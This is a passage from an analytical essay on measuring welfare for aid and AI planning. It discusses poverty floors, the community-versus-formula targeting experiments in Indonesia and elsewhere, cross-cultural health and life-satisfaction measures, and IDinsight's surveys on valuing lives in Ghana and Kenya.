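
By UNDP's count, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers are poor, and the number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. Many programmes will therefore be unable to bring everyone up to the minimum. In the two-district example, the ministry cannot meet a floor of 5 and has to decide which kind of failure is least bad.

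| Programme | Districts below 5 | Total shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cash grants | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Irrigation | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the ministry wants as few districts as possible below the floor, the clinic ties with irrigation and wins on its higher sum. If it minimises the total shortfall, irrigation ties with cash and wins, again on its higher sum. If it minimises the largest shortfall, it funds cash. The guarantee was supposed to settle the districts' disagreement, but a ministry that cannot afford it faces much the same choice as before.

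The choice is starker between individual families. Suppose 60 families each need one sack of grain to reach the floor, 40 hungrier families each need four, and there are 100 sacks. A system that maximises the number of families at the floor brings all 60 better-off families and 10 of the hungrier ones up to it. Always helping the hungriest instead gives those 40 families 2.5 sacks each, leaving every family below the floor.

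*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding randomness to automated decisions. If need measures the strength of a claim, a lottery could give the hungriest families four times the chance of the others. Each of the hungriest families would then have a 57% chance of getting its four sacks, instead of 25% under the first system, but only about 31 families would reach the floor on average, instead of 70. That is a large loss in a food shortage. A lottery is easier to defend when the loss is smaller, for instance when equally needy children compete for a few school places.

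No single programme is responsible for providing everything that people are owed. Nussbaum would share the duties among governments, companies, charities and individuals. A charity with 225 phone calls a week cannot guarantee good health, but it can make sure that its system does not push anyone below the minimum. That narrower promise can conflict with the goal of raising more people above the minimum. If a canal would lift 100 people above the minimum but flood 10 others out of their homes, a system that counts people above the minimum would build it, while a system that treats the minimum as a limit on what it may do to anyone would not, unless somebody first provided for the 10.

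### Agreement for different reasons

Defenders of a minimum need some reason to think that people with different values could accept it. They hope for what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. One parent may want girls to learn to read so that they can study scripture, and another so that they can earn a wage. Nussbaum uses Rawls's word "module" to describe her list of capabilities, which people can attach to whatever religion or philosophy they hold. The list is easier to accept because it requires only that people have these capabilities, not that they use them. She notes that the American Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, yet they support the right to vote and would object only to compulsory voting.

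This hope has some historical support. Sen points out that the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious freedom in India while the Inquisition was still active in Europe, and that Nelson Mandela learned about democracy from meetings at a regent's house where everyone could speak. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with no votes against and eight abstentions. But governments cast those votes, and many have since attached reservations to the UN convention on discrimination against women, often on marriage and family law. Nussbaum herself acknowledges in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant women some items on her list.

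So the claim is plausible for food and survival, but much less plausible for women's freedom within the family, where a minimum might matter most. Sen answers that a right must be able to survive open discussion, whether or not people accept it now. This test protects dissidents in repressive countries, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove, since a defender can always say that the discussion was not open enough. Agreement on general principles also doesn't provide the numbers that software needs. Two villages may both endorse adequate nourishment but disagree about whether a family should get one sack of food or four.

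Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought the idea of an overlapping consensus to AI in 2020. He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to discover the true morality. He suggested that these principles could come from a global consensus on human rights, from what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or from democratic methods of combining their views.

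Gabriel's later work puts more weight on process. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, he criticises the idea that AI should simply follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that these goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved and neglect the need to justify a system to everyone it affects. If FarmerChat tells a farmer how to draw more water from a shared well, it serves her intentions, but her neighbours also have a claim to the water. Gabriel and Keeling want AI to follow principles produced by fair processes. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest impartial deliberation as a way to find such principles.

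A fair process could still produce a decision to abandon the landless. The best reply is that the process cannot be fair without some of the minimum. People who are starving, or who fear a beating if they speak, cannot take part on equal terms. This justifies guaranteeing food, physical safety and free speech before anyone votes. It is a weaker case for guaranteeing play or contact with nature, because people can debate those well without already having them.

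### Who wrote the list

Nussbaum, an American professor, drew up her list by philosophical argument, so Sen's complaint about lists that theorists choose without public discussion applies to it. Khader thinks that Western feminists such as Nussbaum portray women as victims of backward cultures. But a list's origin does not show that any item on it is wrong. Sen also warns that supposedly foreign criticism often matches what dissenters inside a country already say, and the landless in East may well want an outsider's rule that protects them from their own council.

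A more serious doubt is whether a funder may impose a minimum at all. Nussbaum separates justifying her list from enforcing it. She offers it as a basis for persuading governments, and accepts military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases. A funder that builds a minimum into a village's AI system goes beyond persuasion, because the village cannot argue with the code and may lose the money if it refuses. Her argument shows at most that the funder's list is good, not that the funder may impose it.

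Sen wants people in different countries to examine one another's practices, and he mentions American executions alongside stonings under the Taliban. Aid, however, lets a foundation in California set a minimum for East without giving East any way to set one for California. Letting recipients help write the minimum, and revise it on a fixed date, would reduce this imbalance, but they would still have to agree on what counts as adequate food or good health.

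## Do communities mean the same thing by welfare?

One measure of welfare could serve both North and South if people in each mean the same thing by being well off. Otherwise, using a single measure imposes on at least one of them a definition of welfare it does not share. Much of the evidence comes from programmes that produced two lists of the poor, one using a formula and one drawn up by villagers.

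### Names on a string

Indonesia's government had good reason to compare the two methods. From 2005 it paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households in times of economic crisis, but the World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47% of the poor got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests about the lists of recipients. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) describe the experiment that followed. They ran it with the national statistics bureau in 640 subvillages (neighbourhoods of about 54 households) in three provinces.

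Each subvillage was randomly assigned one of three methods. In 209 of them, officials used a proxy means test. They visited every home, recorded 49 items such as wall material, motorbikes and schooling, and used a district-specific formula to predict consumption per person.

In another 214, residents ranked one another at a meeting. They spent 15 minutes listing what sets poor households apart from wealthy ones. A facilitator then hung a string from wall to wall and marked one end "poorest". He held up cards naming two households and asked which was better off, then placed the other cards in the same way until every household had a position.

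The remaining 217 used a hybrid, in which residents ranked households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom. The organisers set the number of recipients in advance, at about 30% of households overall. Each recipient got a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

The researchers had surveyed consumption beforehand. They counted a household as misplaced if it consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, and got nothing, or if it consumed more and got the money. The formula misplaced 30% of households, while the community ranking and the hybrid each misplaced about 3 percentage points more. This gap was significant only at the 10% level and came mostly from households near the line. Communities identified the very poorest at least as well as the formula did. In a simulation with payments of $10 a month, the poverty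 rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula's list and to 32.0% with the communities' list.

Residents were much happier with the community lists. The comment boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints per subvillage under the formula and about 0.6 under community ranking. Among subvillage heads, 57% said the method was appropriate under the formula, compared with 94% under community ranking. The researchers saw no case for the hybrid, which was as inaccurate as community ranking and less popular.

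### Favouritism, ignorance or another idea of poverty

The researchers tested whether the communities' lists differed from the formula's because of elite capture, in which local leaders steer benefits to themselves and their allies. They opened half of the ranking meetings to everyone. For the other half, the subvillage head chose at most seven people to attend, such as teachers and religious leaders. The two kinds of meeting misplaced almost the same share of households.

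Leaders could have dominated the open meetings too, so the researchers also checked who ended up on the lists. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be on a community list than on the formula's. Most of this gap disappeared when only leaders attended, but even then they were no more likely to be listed than under the formula. This is good evidence against elite capture in these meetings, though the $3 at stake gave leaders little incentive to cheat.

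Tiredness may explain part of the gap. The cards came up in random order, and communities placed the early households about as accurately as the formula did. The last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misplaced than the first, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The remaining explanations are ignorance and a different idea of poverty. The researchers compared each method's ranking with four others: measured consumption, the private rankings that eight households gave one another, the subvillage head's ranking, and each household's rating of itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows approximate correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

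| Compared with | Proxy means test | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Subvillage head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' own ratings | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Only the hybrid matches consumption less well than community ranking does, but community ranking matches every other measure best. Its match with the neighbours' private rankings proves little, because neighbours could all believe the same mistaken gossip. The households' ratings of themselves are better evidence because, as Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010) argued in an earlier version of the paper, people presumably know their own circumstances. Those ratings correlated 0.45 with what the neighbours thought of them and only 0.26 with their consumption. The neighbours also knew things that the formula missed. When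 two households had the same formula score, the neighbours tended to rank the one that consumed more as richer.

Villagers' rankings differed from rankings by consumption in consistent ways. If a widow's household and another household consumed the same amount, villagers at the meetings ranked the widow's about 11 percentile points lower. They treated families with ties to local leaders as richer than their consumption suggested, perhaps because such families can expect help in a bad year. They also considered large families better off than small ones with the same consumption per person. They ranked families that spent more on tobacco and alcohol as slightly poorer, so they do not seem to have used the ranking to punish bad habits.

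Alatas and colleagues conclude that communities have a different concept of poverty. The evidence counts against ignorance as the main explanation, but "a different concept" could mean several things. The adjustment for large families corrects a flaw in consumption per person that most economists would accept, since eight people sharing a roof and a cooking fire each spend less on them than two would. The adjustment for widows may be a forecast. A widow who eats as well as her neighbour this month may be more likely to go hungry next year, and someone who defends a single measure of poverty could add that risk to it. Villagers disagree with the government about values only if they would still favour a widow whose future was as secure as her neighbour's, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they would.

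The drop in complaints is also hard to interpret. Residents were just as satisfied after leaders-only meetings, so attending the meeting does not explain it. They may have liked the names on the list, or just knowing that somebody local had chosen them.

The experiment compared villagers' idea of poverty with the government's definition, not with the ideas of villagers elsewhere. The gap between the two methods did not differ significantly between urban and rural areas, or between Java and the other islands. Holding meetings in the afternoon raised women's share of attendance by about 10 percentage points, to 49%, but did not change the results. These findings are consistent with a widely shared idea of poverty that is broader than consumption, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a single measure that includes more than consumption.

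### From Indonesia to Bangladesh

The result has held up well within Indonesia. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving four of the five original researchers, covers two much larger programmes. One was a trial from 2010 and 2011 in which villages chose who would receive almost $1,000 over six years. Households on the community lists consumed about 10% more than those the formula chose, compared with 6% in the $3 experiment. Residents were again more satisfied with community targeting, and the community lists again matched neighbours' rankings better. However, the communities started from a partial list that the formula had produced, which probably made the two methods' choices more similar.

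In the other programme, which was national, village governments chose more than 8 million households for Covid payments in 2020, without outside facilitators. Every village used this method, so the researchers could compare it only with a simulated formula, which would have chosen poorer households by a similar margin. In all three programmes, communities favoured widows over other people with the same consumption. This is strong evidence that the preference is stable across a country with hundreds of ethnic groups.

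Studies from other countries support part of this. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages in Niger to community selection, a proxy means test or a formula for finding households short of food. Households selected by the proxy means test consumed 15% less than those selected by communities, a wider gap than in Indonesia. The methods did about equally well at finding people with few assets, low incomes or too little food. The proxy means test also matched residents' own views of who was poor about as well as community selection did, so there is little sign that villagers had an idea of poverty that the test missed.

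People in Niger did not prefer local selection either. Premand and Schnitzer (2021) report that people who received nothing found the formulas more legitimate than selection by local committees. Almost half of the respondents said that committee members might try to benefit themselves, and the researchers found that some had tried. Using several committees per village and combining their rankings reduced the damage from these attempts.

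In Malawi, the government largely lets hereditary chiefs choose who gets farm supplies and food aid. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020), in *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting*, followed 1,559 households and measured need by their spending on food other than staples. By that standard, 14% of households wrongly received farm supplies from the chiefs in 2012, compared with 11% under a simulated formula and 13% under a random draw. But the chiefs' mistakes were much smaller than random ones, because they mostly involved households near the cutoff for need. A chief's relatives were 12 percentage points more likely than others to get food aid, but this did little harm to the targeting because they were no richer than other villagers.

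The chiefs were also better than the formula at reaching families hit by drought or flood, and they steered fertiliser towards farmers who would grow the most extra maize with it, mainly in villages where people share a lot with one another. A chief who does this may agree entirely with the government about who is poor, but expect the poor to eat better if those farmers get the fertiliser. Widowed and divorced women were no more likely than others to be on the chiefs' lists once other traits were taken into account, so the Indonesian preference for widows is not universal, at least among chiefs.

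The most serious challenge comes from *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), which compared a proxy means test, a phone-data model like Togo's and community meetings in 180 neighbourhoods of Cox's Bazar district, Bangladesh. At each meeting, 12 to 25 residents picked the fifth of households they judged to have the lowest socioeconomic status. The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households by consumption, the phone model 32% and the meetings 26%, compared with 21% for a random draw.

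As in Indonesia, the meetings favoured widows and widowers. But their lists matched people's ratings of their own wealth only slightly better than they matched consumption. The proxy means test matched those self-ratings better than the meetings did, and the phone model matched them about as well. If the meetings had captured a truer idea of poverty, their lists should have matched the self-ratings best. When the researchers asked neighbours privately, the answers matched consumption about twice as well as the meetings' lists did, so the meetings may have lost information that people had.

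The comparison was somewhat unfair to the meetings because they took place in November, eight months after the consumption survey, whereas the gap in Indonesia averaged 44 days. Families' circumstances can change a good deal in that time. In Malawi, a household's food spending in one survey correlated only about 0.4 with its food spending in the next. The proxy means test also had the advantage of using data from the same survey that measured consumption.

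The Indonesian result holds up in part. Formulas predict consumption better than local people do in all four countries, which is what they were designed to do. But the idea that villagers define welfare differently fits Indonesia much better than it fits Niger or Bangladesh, and the extra satisfaction did not appear in Niger. A programme that finds a gap between a village's list and a formula's should not assume that the gap reflects local values. Asking people privately how poor they feel is a cheap way to check.

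Better software will not by itself close the gap between household spending and what communities mean by welfare. In Indonesia, a machine-learning formula missed 28% of poor households, and modelling regions separately cut that to 20% (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025, *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*). But the study still measures success by expenditure per person, so choosing a widow whose spending is just above the poverty line would count as an error, even if all her neighbours would choose her.

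### Which of two people is healthier

The best evidence for agreement comes from health. Joshua Salomon and colleagues, in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012), tested whether people in very different societies judge illnesses alike. They surveyed almost 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,000 or so online. Respondents heard or read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The researchers used these answers to rank 220 conditions and estimate how much they differed in severity. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

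The agreement between, for example, Tanzanian villagers and American telephone respondents is impressive. The DALY's current weights come from this work, and they are the strongest reason to think at least one part of welfare can have a common scale.

The Norwegian health economist Erik Nord replied in 2013 that the study overstated international agreement, and that it was unclear what respondents meant by "healthier". They might have been thinking of disease, what a person can do or how good their life is. The choice of question affects the weights. The weight for blindness fell from 0.6 to about 0.2 under the new method, probably because many people think of a blind person as healthy but disabled.

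The correlations are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The researchers compared each country's answers with pooled results that included those same answers. The conditions ranged from mild anaemia to acute schizophrenia, and almost anyone would rank those two in the same order. High correlations can also hide large differences in how much people value health. Suppose people in North give three conditions weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and people in South give them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation is 1, but curing any of these conditions is worth twice as much in North relative to cash or saving a life. The household surveys could not detect such a difference, because the researchers set the scale between full health and death using only the online survey, whose respondents were unusually well educated.

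Infertility can harm a woman's welfare far more than her health. Its DALY weight is about 0.01, close to that of mild hearing loss, but in many societies a woman who cannot conceive risks divorce and disgrace. Defenders reply that the weights measure loss of health, and that disgrace should be counted separately. This is a fair defence of the DALY as a health measure, but it means that people in the five countries could agree on every health weight and still disagree about how badly infertility damages a woman's life.

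### Four out of ten

Life-satisfaction questions avoid that problem by letting each person decide what matters. But a score of 4 in Malawi may not mean the same as a 4 in Peru, and adding up WELLBYs across countries requires every point to represent the same amount of welfare, whoever reports it.

Researchers can test whether communities mean the same thing by welfare with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate along with themselves. If Peruvians give a fictional farmer a 6 and Malawians give him a 4, the two groups are probably using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust each group's self-ratings to match. Gary King and colleagues showed in 2004 that this adjustment can reverse a ranking. When asked how much say they had in government, Chinese respondents reported more than Mexicans did, although Mexico had competitive elections. But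 about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below a fictional person who had no say at all, and the adjusted results put Mexico ahead.

Life satisfaction ratings have a similar problem, because people use the scale differently. *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Viola Angelini and colleagues, 2014) studied people over 50 in ten European countries and found that these differences explained much of the gap between countries. Adjusting for them changed the ranking. Martin Ravallion, Kristen Himelein and Kathleen Beegle used vignettes about economic welfare in Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania. People's scales varied so much that the researchers doubted whether poverty rates based on self-ratings were meaningful, but the differences barely affected estimates of which traits go with feeling poor. Self-ratings may therefore be more useful for learning what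 improves people's lives than for ranking countries.

Vignettes work only if everyone sees the invented person the same way. A story about an old man whose sons have all left for the city may sound like success in one village and abandonment in another. Adjusting for how each village rates him would then remove a real difference in values by treating it as a difference in how people use the rating scale.

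Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Even if everyone uses the scale identically, the answers show only an order. A 6 is better than a 5, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Suppose everyone in one village answers 5, while in another village half answer 3 and half answer 8. The second village has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Now suppose that a life rated 3 is bad enough to count as a 1. The second village's average falls to 4.5, below the first village's, although nobody has changed an answer. Bond and Lang showed that prominent findings about happiness, including those on income and marriage, could be reversed in this way.

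Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many of these reversals require the steps to be very unequal, and that people seem to use such scales roughly evenly. This weakens the objection, though it is hard to rule out when two averages are close. If a well-run trial finds that a programme makes people more likely to reach 4 or above, 5 or above and so on up the scale, stretching the steps cannot reverse the result, provided each answer stands for one level of satisfaction. Comparing people with and without a programme in the same villages is therefore much safer than comparing a point gained in Malawi with a point gained in Peru.

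Even if people's answers were perfectly comparable, they would still describe individuals. *Putting the "We" Into Well-Being* (Kuba Krys and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 2,036 people in 12 countries. People in more individualistic countries reported higher satisfaction with their own lives, but this link weakened when the survey included questions about family life or living in harmony with others. A country can therefore seem to be doing worse partly because the question is about something its people value less.

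Cash programmes can also damage relationships in ways that recipients' own scores don't show. Premand and Schnitzer cite a study by Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah of an Indonesian programme that chose recipients with a mixture of local lists and a formula. The programme increased crime and weakened trust and cooperation within communities. Evaluators who asked only recipients how satisfied they were could have recorded a success. Surveying everyone in the village would catch some of the harm, but the Ubuntu tradition would still object to counting a broken friendship as two people's separate losses.

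### Which parts of welfare travel

People in very different places name much the same parts of a good life. *Crying Out for Change* (2000), by Deepa Narayan, Robert Chambers and colleagues, draws on discussions with more than 20,000 poor people in 23 countries. They often mentioned having enough to eat, a healthy body, good relations with others, security and some freedom to choose. But what counted as good relations or security varied from place to place.

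Communities agree most on how to rank most illnesses by severity, and a health system could reasonably use the same ranking in both North and South. Severe hunger and very low consumption are almost as widely accepted as signs of poor welfare, since no community in these studies seems to have thought them unimportant. Consumption per person is a usable rough measure once it is adjusted for family size, but it leaves out insecurity, which local people often know more about than a formula can show. How much extra priority a widow should get is a question for local people.

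Levels of life satisfaction are hard to compare between countries, though measuring changes within one place is more reliable. Social standing, kinship and harmony are the hardest to compare. Nearly everyone values them, but a scale that captures disgrace in one village may measure nothing important in another.

A planner could therefore build a common measure around illness and hunger without overruling many people. But that measure would not be enough to choose between the clinic and the cash grants, because two districts can agree that malaria is worse than anaemia and that hunger is terrible, and still disagree about how many weeks of hunger are as bad as one case of malaria.

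## Can people's trade-offs between lives, health and income be measured?

To compare the clinic with the cash grants, a planner has to know how much income people would give up for better health or a lower risk of death. Economists can ask people what they would pay to make their own death slightly less likely, or ask them to choose between programmes for their community. The answers are called stated preferences. Economists can also study revealed preferences, which are the choices people make when real money and real danger are involved.

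### From a small risk to the value of a death

Most people would give everything they own to avoid certain death, so researchers ask about small risks. In 2019 IDinsight's interviewers in Ghana and Kenya described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would lower this to 15. Respondents said they would pay about $169 on average for the medicine for anyone aged five or over, according to GiveWell, which funded the survey. If 200 people took the medicine, it would prevent 200 × 5/1,000 = 1 death on average, and together they would pay 200 × $169 = $33,800.

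Economists call this $33,800 the value of a statistical life. It adds up what many people would each pay for a little more safety, so it does not mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount. IDinsight divided it by $286, which is what a typical recipient of GiveDirectly's cash consumes in a year, and so roughly the cost of doubling that person's consumption for a year. On GiveWell's scale, preventing one death then counts as much as 118 such doublings.

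Few researchers have run such surveys in very poor places. Analysts usually borrow a value from a rich country and shrink it to fit local incomes:

value in poor country = value in rich country × (poor income / rich income)^e

The exponent e sets how fast the value falls as income falls. Suppose a country with an average income of $60,000 uses a value of $10 million, and the poor country's average income is $3,000. The borrowed value is $500,000 if e is 1 but only about $112,000 if e is 1.5. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2019 study, puts the value for an adult at about $78,600 after adjusting for local prices. That is more than double what the formula predicts for people this poor when e is 1.5. Surveys in Tanzania and Burkina Faso also found high values relative to income. If these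 results are right, ministries that rely on borrowed values are turning down health programmes that their poorest citizens would want.

### What people in Ghana and Kenya answered

IDinsight surveyed 1,820 low-income people in two Kenyan counties and two districts of Ghana. They lived on about $300 a year, and more than half could not read and write. Interviewers therefore explained probability using lotteries, dangerous roads and pictures of 1,000 people before asking about the medicine. They let people pay in instalments over ten years, because few could have raised the money at once.

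Respondents were also asked to choose between programs as if they were deciding for their community. In one question, Program A saved six children under age five and gave $1,000 each to five families, while Program B saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Anyone who chose A valued one more child's life at more than $5,000 in cash for poor families. Interviewers then increased the cash option, up to $10 million, to see when the respondent would switch.

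| Method | Death of a child under five | Death of someone five or over |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for a lower risk | $40,763 (143 doublings) | $33,798 (118) |
| Choices for the community | $91,049 (318) | $47,644 (167) |
| Average of the two | $65,906 (230) | $40,721 (142) |

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* uses the averages as its central estimates. Giving the two methods equal weight is itself a judgement, and it matters a lot for a young child because one method's result is more than twice the other's.

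Respondents valued young children most under both methods, but they may favour the young in general rather than under-fives in particular. In Redfern and colleagues' analysis of the community choices, a child under five counted 2.45 times as much as an adult under 40, and a child of 5 to 18 counted 2.36 times as much. The model gave people over 40 a negative value, which the researchers sensibly do not take literally. Respondents had chosen the young over the old so often that the model could not produce a reasonable estimate.

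The payment method has a weakness that affects every figure in its row, which is that people's offers don't rise in proportion to the cut in risk. People whom interviewers first offered a cut of 10 in 1,000 instead of 5 would pay more, but not twice as much. In an earlier pilot, people offered only about twice as much for a medicine that was 30 times as effective. The calculation divides the payment by the cut in risk, so the value of a death averted would have been about 15 times lower with the larger cut. IDinsight used 5 in 1,000 largely to match other studies, and GiveWell notes that a much larger cut would probably have produced much lower values. Surveys in rich countries have the same problem.

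People in the two countries also gave very different answers. In Ghana, 52% always chose to save more children, however much cash was on offer, compared with 24% in Kenya. The estimated value of a life was 700 doublings in Ghana and 50 in Kenya, but this gap means little because neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The amount people would pay for the medicine varied between regions too.

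IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the respondents with pushing GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. The new weights barely changed GiveWell's grants in 2019, but their effect since then may well be larger, because GiveWell has kept the value of a death averted at roughly 100 doublings.

### Trying again in 2025

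In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083, mostly for new pilots, to find out whether better questions would produce more believable answers (GiveWell, *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, 2025). IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and in Bahraich, Uttar Pradesh, India.

Some of the changes were meant to reduce confusion, such as having respondents explain the question back to the interviewer and rate how sure they were of their answers. Others were meant to make imaginary choices more like real ones. Interviewers warned respondents that people often answer such questions differently from how they would act, and gave them time to think. IDinsight also tried rewarding honesty. One method pays people for accurately predicting what others would choose, on the theory that people describe others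 more honestly than they describe themselves. Another, the Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy.

None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents still refused every offer of cash, much like the 24% of Kenyans who did so six years earlier. IDinsight recommended going back to the 2019 questions about paying for a lower risk.

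The techniques may have failed for several reasons. They correct carelessness and flattery, so they would not change answers that were already sincere. IDinsight also had no true values to compare the answers with, so it could check only whether they were consistent, for example whether people would pay more for a larger cut in risk. GiveWell also planned full pilots of only 100 people per country, so a modest improvement would have been easy to miss.

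The pilots also covered anaemia and contraception. Many people would not name a number of cash transfers they would prefer to a programme reducing anaemia in children. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman who was not yet pregnant, nearly everyone said no amount of cash would be enough. It worked better to guide people to picture the situation and then ask what they would pay for family planning. But people already knew what contraceptives cost, and their offers tended to stay close to the market price.

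GiveWell had estimated a 70% chance that it would decide by December 2025 to fund a follow-up survey, and IDinsight later reported that GiveWell was preparing to add such questions to upcoming surveys. GiveWell's *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026), a plan for granting at least $500 million, does not list moral weights among the year's projects. In July 2026 GiveWell signed three-year contracts with IDinsight and another research group, Innovations for Poverty Action, under which it expects $6 million to $20 million of survey work (*Survey Delivery Units*, 2026). The contracts would make a new preference survey easier to run, but GiveWell did not announce one with them.

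### People who always save the child

Across both countries in 2019, 38% of respondents always chose to save more children, 8% always chose cash, and 54% switched at some point. About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less per child. So about 35% of respondents valued a child's life at $30,000 or less, about 27% at between $30,000 and $10 million, and 38% at more than $10 million.

The middle person in this group is a switcher whose value is above $30,000, or about 105 doublings. The average is at least $3.8 million, or more than 13,000 doublings, even if each of the 38 is entered at exactly $10 million. An AI system could therefore learn very different weights from the same answers, depending on whether it used the middle person or the average. In Ghana even the middle person never switched, so a system that used that person's answer would have no upper limit on the weight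 for a child's life.

IDinsight fitted a model in which a programme's appeal is β₁ × lives saved + β₂ × cash transfers, plus a random term, and took β₁/β₂ as the value of a life. The model assumes that everyone has the same preferences, which Redfern and colleagues admit is unrealistic. When people ignore extra cash, β₂ falls towards zero, which makes β₁/β₂ very large and unstable. This is why the estimate for Ghana was so imprecise.

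GiveWell accepted that values above $10 million might be sincere but considered them unhelpful for dividing a budget. It called them an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence, because they would imply that governments of poor countries should behave very differently. This is a weak reason to doubt the respondents, since a government's budget may be a poor guide to what its poorest citizens value, and it is better to ask why people refused.

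Confusion explains some of the survey's results but probably not most of these refusals. Only 34% of respondents knew at first that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, but the community choices involved no small probabilities. About 95% of people rejected a programme that was plainly worse, and IDinsight excluded those who failed this test or answered a repeated question inconsistently.

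Some people understood the question but doubted that families would use the cash well. IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary* reports that in the last of the 2018 pilots, 21% had what IDinsight considered misconceptions about how families would use it, such as expecting them to spend it on alcohol or fancy furniture. GiveWell points to robust evidence that cash improves poor families' food and housing. An AI system that learned from these refusals would mistake people's predictions about how families spend money for their values. It should describe the result instead of the money, for example "ten families eat better for a year", and leave out answers that still rest on a misunderstanding. Planners could abuse this rule to discard answers they dislike, as they could with adaptive preferences, so they should publish how many answers they drop and why.

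Politeness is harder to rule out. Respondents may worry that choosing cash over a child's life will sound callous to an interviewer. If that explains their answers, the weight they really place on a child's life is finite and lower than they say, and a system that used those answers as its objective would spend too little on raising incomes. But in the 2018 pilots, respondents were willing to give another answer that sounds harsh, with 60% of 158 people choosing a cash transfer for one household over saving the life of a 60-year-old. Several of the 2025 techniques were meant to reduce politeness, so their failure is also some evidence against this explanation.

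### When the risk is real

People's behaviour can help check whether they exaggerate in interviews. Travellers from Sierra Leone's capital to its main airport have to cross a stretch of water, and for years they could choose a ferry, helicopter, hovercraft or water taxi, which differed in price, speed and danger. Gianmarco León and Edward Miguel studied these choices in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2017) and found that African travellers behaved as if preventing one death were worth about $577,000. Air travellers are much richer than IDinsight's respondents, so this figure does not apply to those respondents, but the travellers did accept some risk of death to save money or time.

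Poorer people's choices can imply that they place a very low monetary value on preventing a death. In *Spring Cleaning* (2011), Michael Kremer and colleagues studied how much farther households in rural Kenya would walk to a spring with cleaner water. They converted the extra walking time into money and estimated that families valued preventing a child's death at no more than about $769. That is worth less than doubling three people's consumption for a year. By GiveWell's rough figures, the money that prevents one child's death from malaria could instead double consumption for seven or eight people for a year. A system that relied on the $769 estimate would therefore hand out cash instead of mosquito nets.

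But these choices don't show how much parents love their children, because a family may not know how many illnesses the cleaner spring prevents. Low use of chlorine is hard to interpret for the same reason. GiveWell reports that an independent survey of one water programme found much less chlorination than the charity's own monitoring had indicated. People who don't use the chlorine may care little about the risk, but they may also dislike the taste or not believe that it works.

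Poverty also limits what people can choose. A mother who buys food instead of a vaccine may not have had money for both, so her choice doesn't show that she would sell her child's safety for the price of the vaccine. In the 2018 pilots, one question about what people would pay implied a value of only $3,757, and IDinsight thought people gave low answers because they had little cash at hand. A later version with small instalments implied $13,600, although only 41 people answered it. When interviewers asked how a donor's money should be used, the value rose above $10 million. Respondents no longer had to find the money themselves, though the question had changed in other ways too.

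Even honest and well-informed payments would be dangerous to use directly. If someone living on $300 a year offers $150 for a medicine, and someone living on $3,000 offers $1,500, both give up half a year's consumption. A system that counts dollars would treat the richer person's safety as worth ten times as much. Counting in doublings of consumption removes this difference, but some differences in power remain. In 2019, men offered more than women to lower their own risk of death, even after the researchers adjusted for household consumption. A woman with less say over the family's money may have less to offer. An AI system that learned separate weights for men and women from these payments would give priority to protecting men.

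People's observed choices show that they trade safety for other things, but they don't give a reliable rate for that trade. These choices are most useful as evidence when people know the risk and can afford every option, and the very poor are the least likely to meet both conditions.

### A refusal as a moral rule

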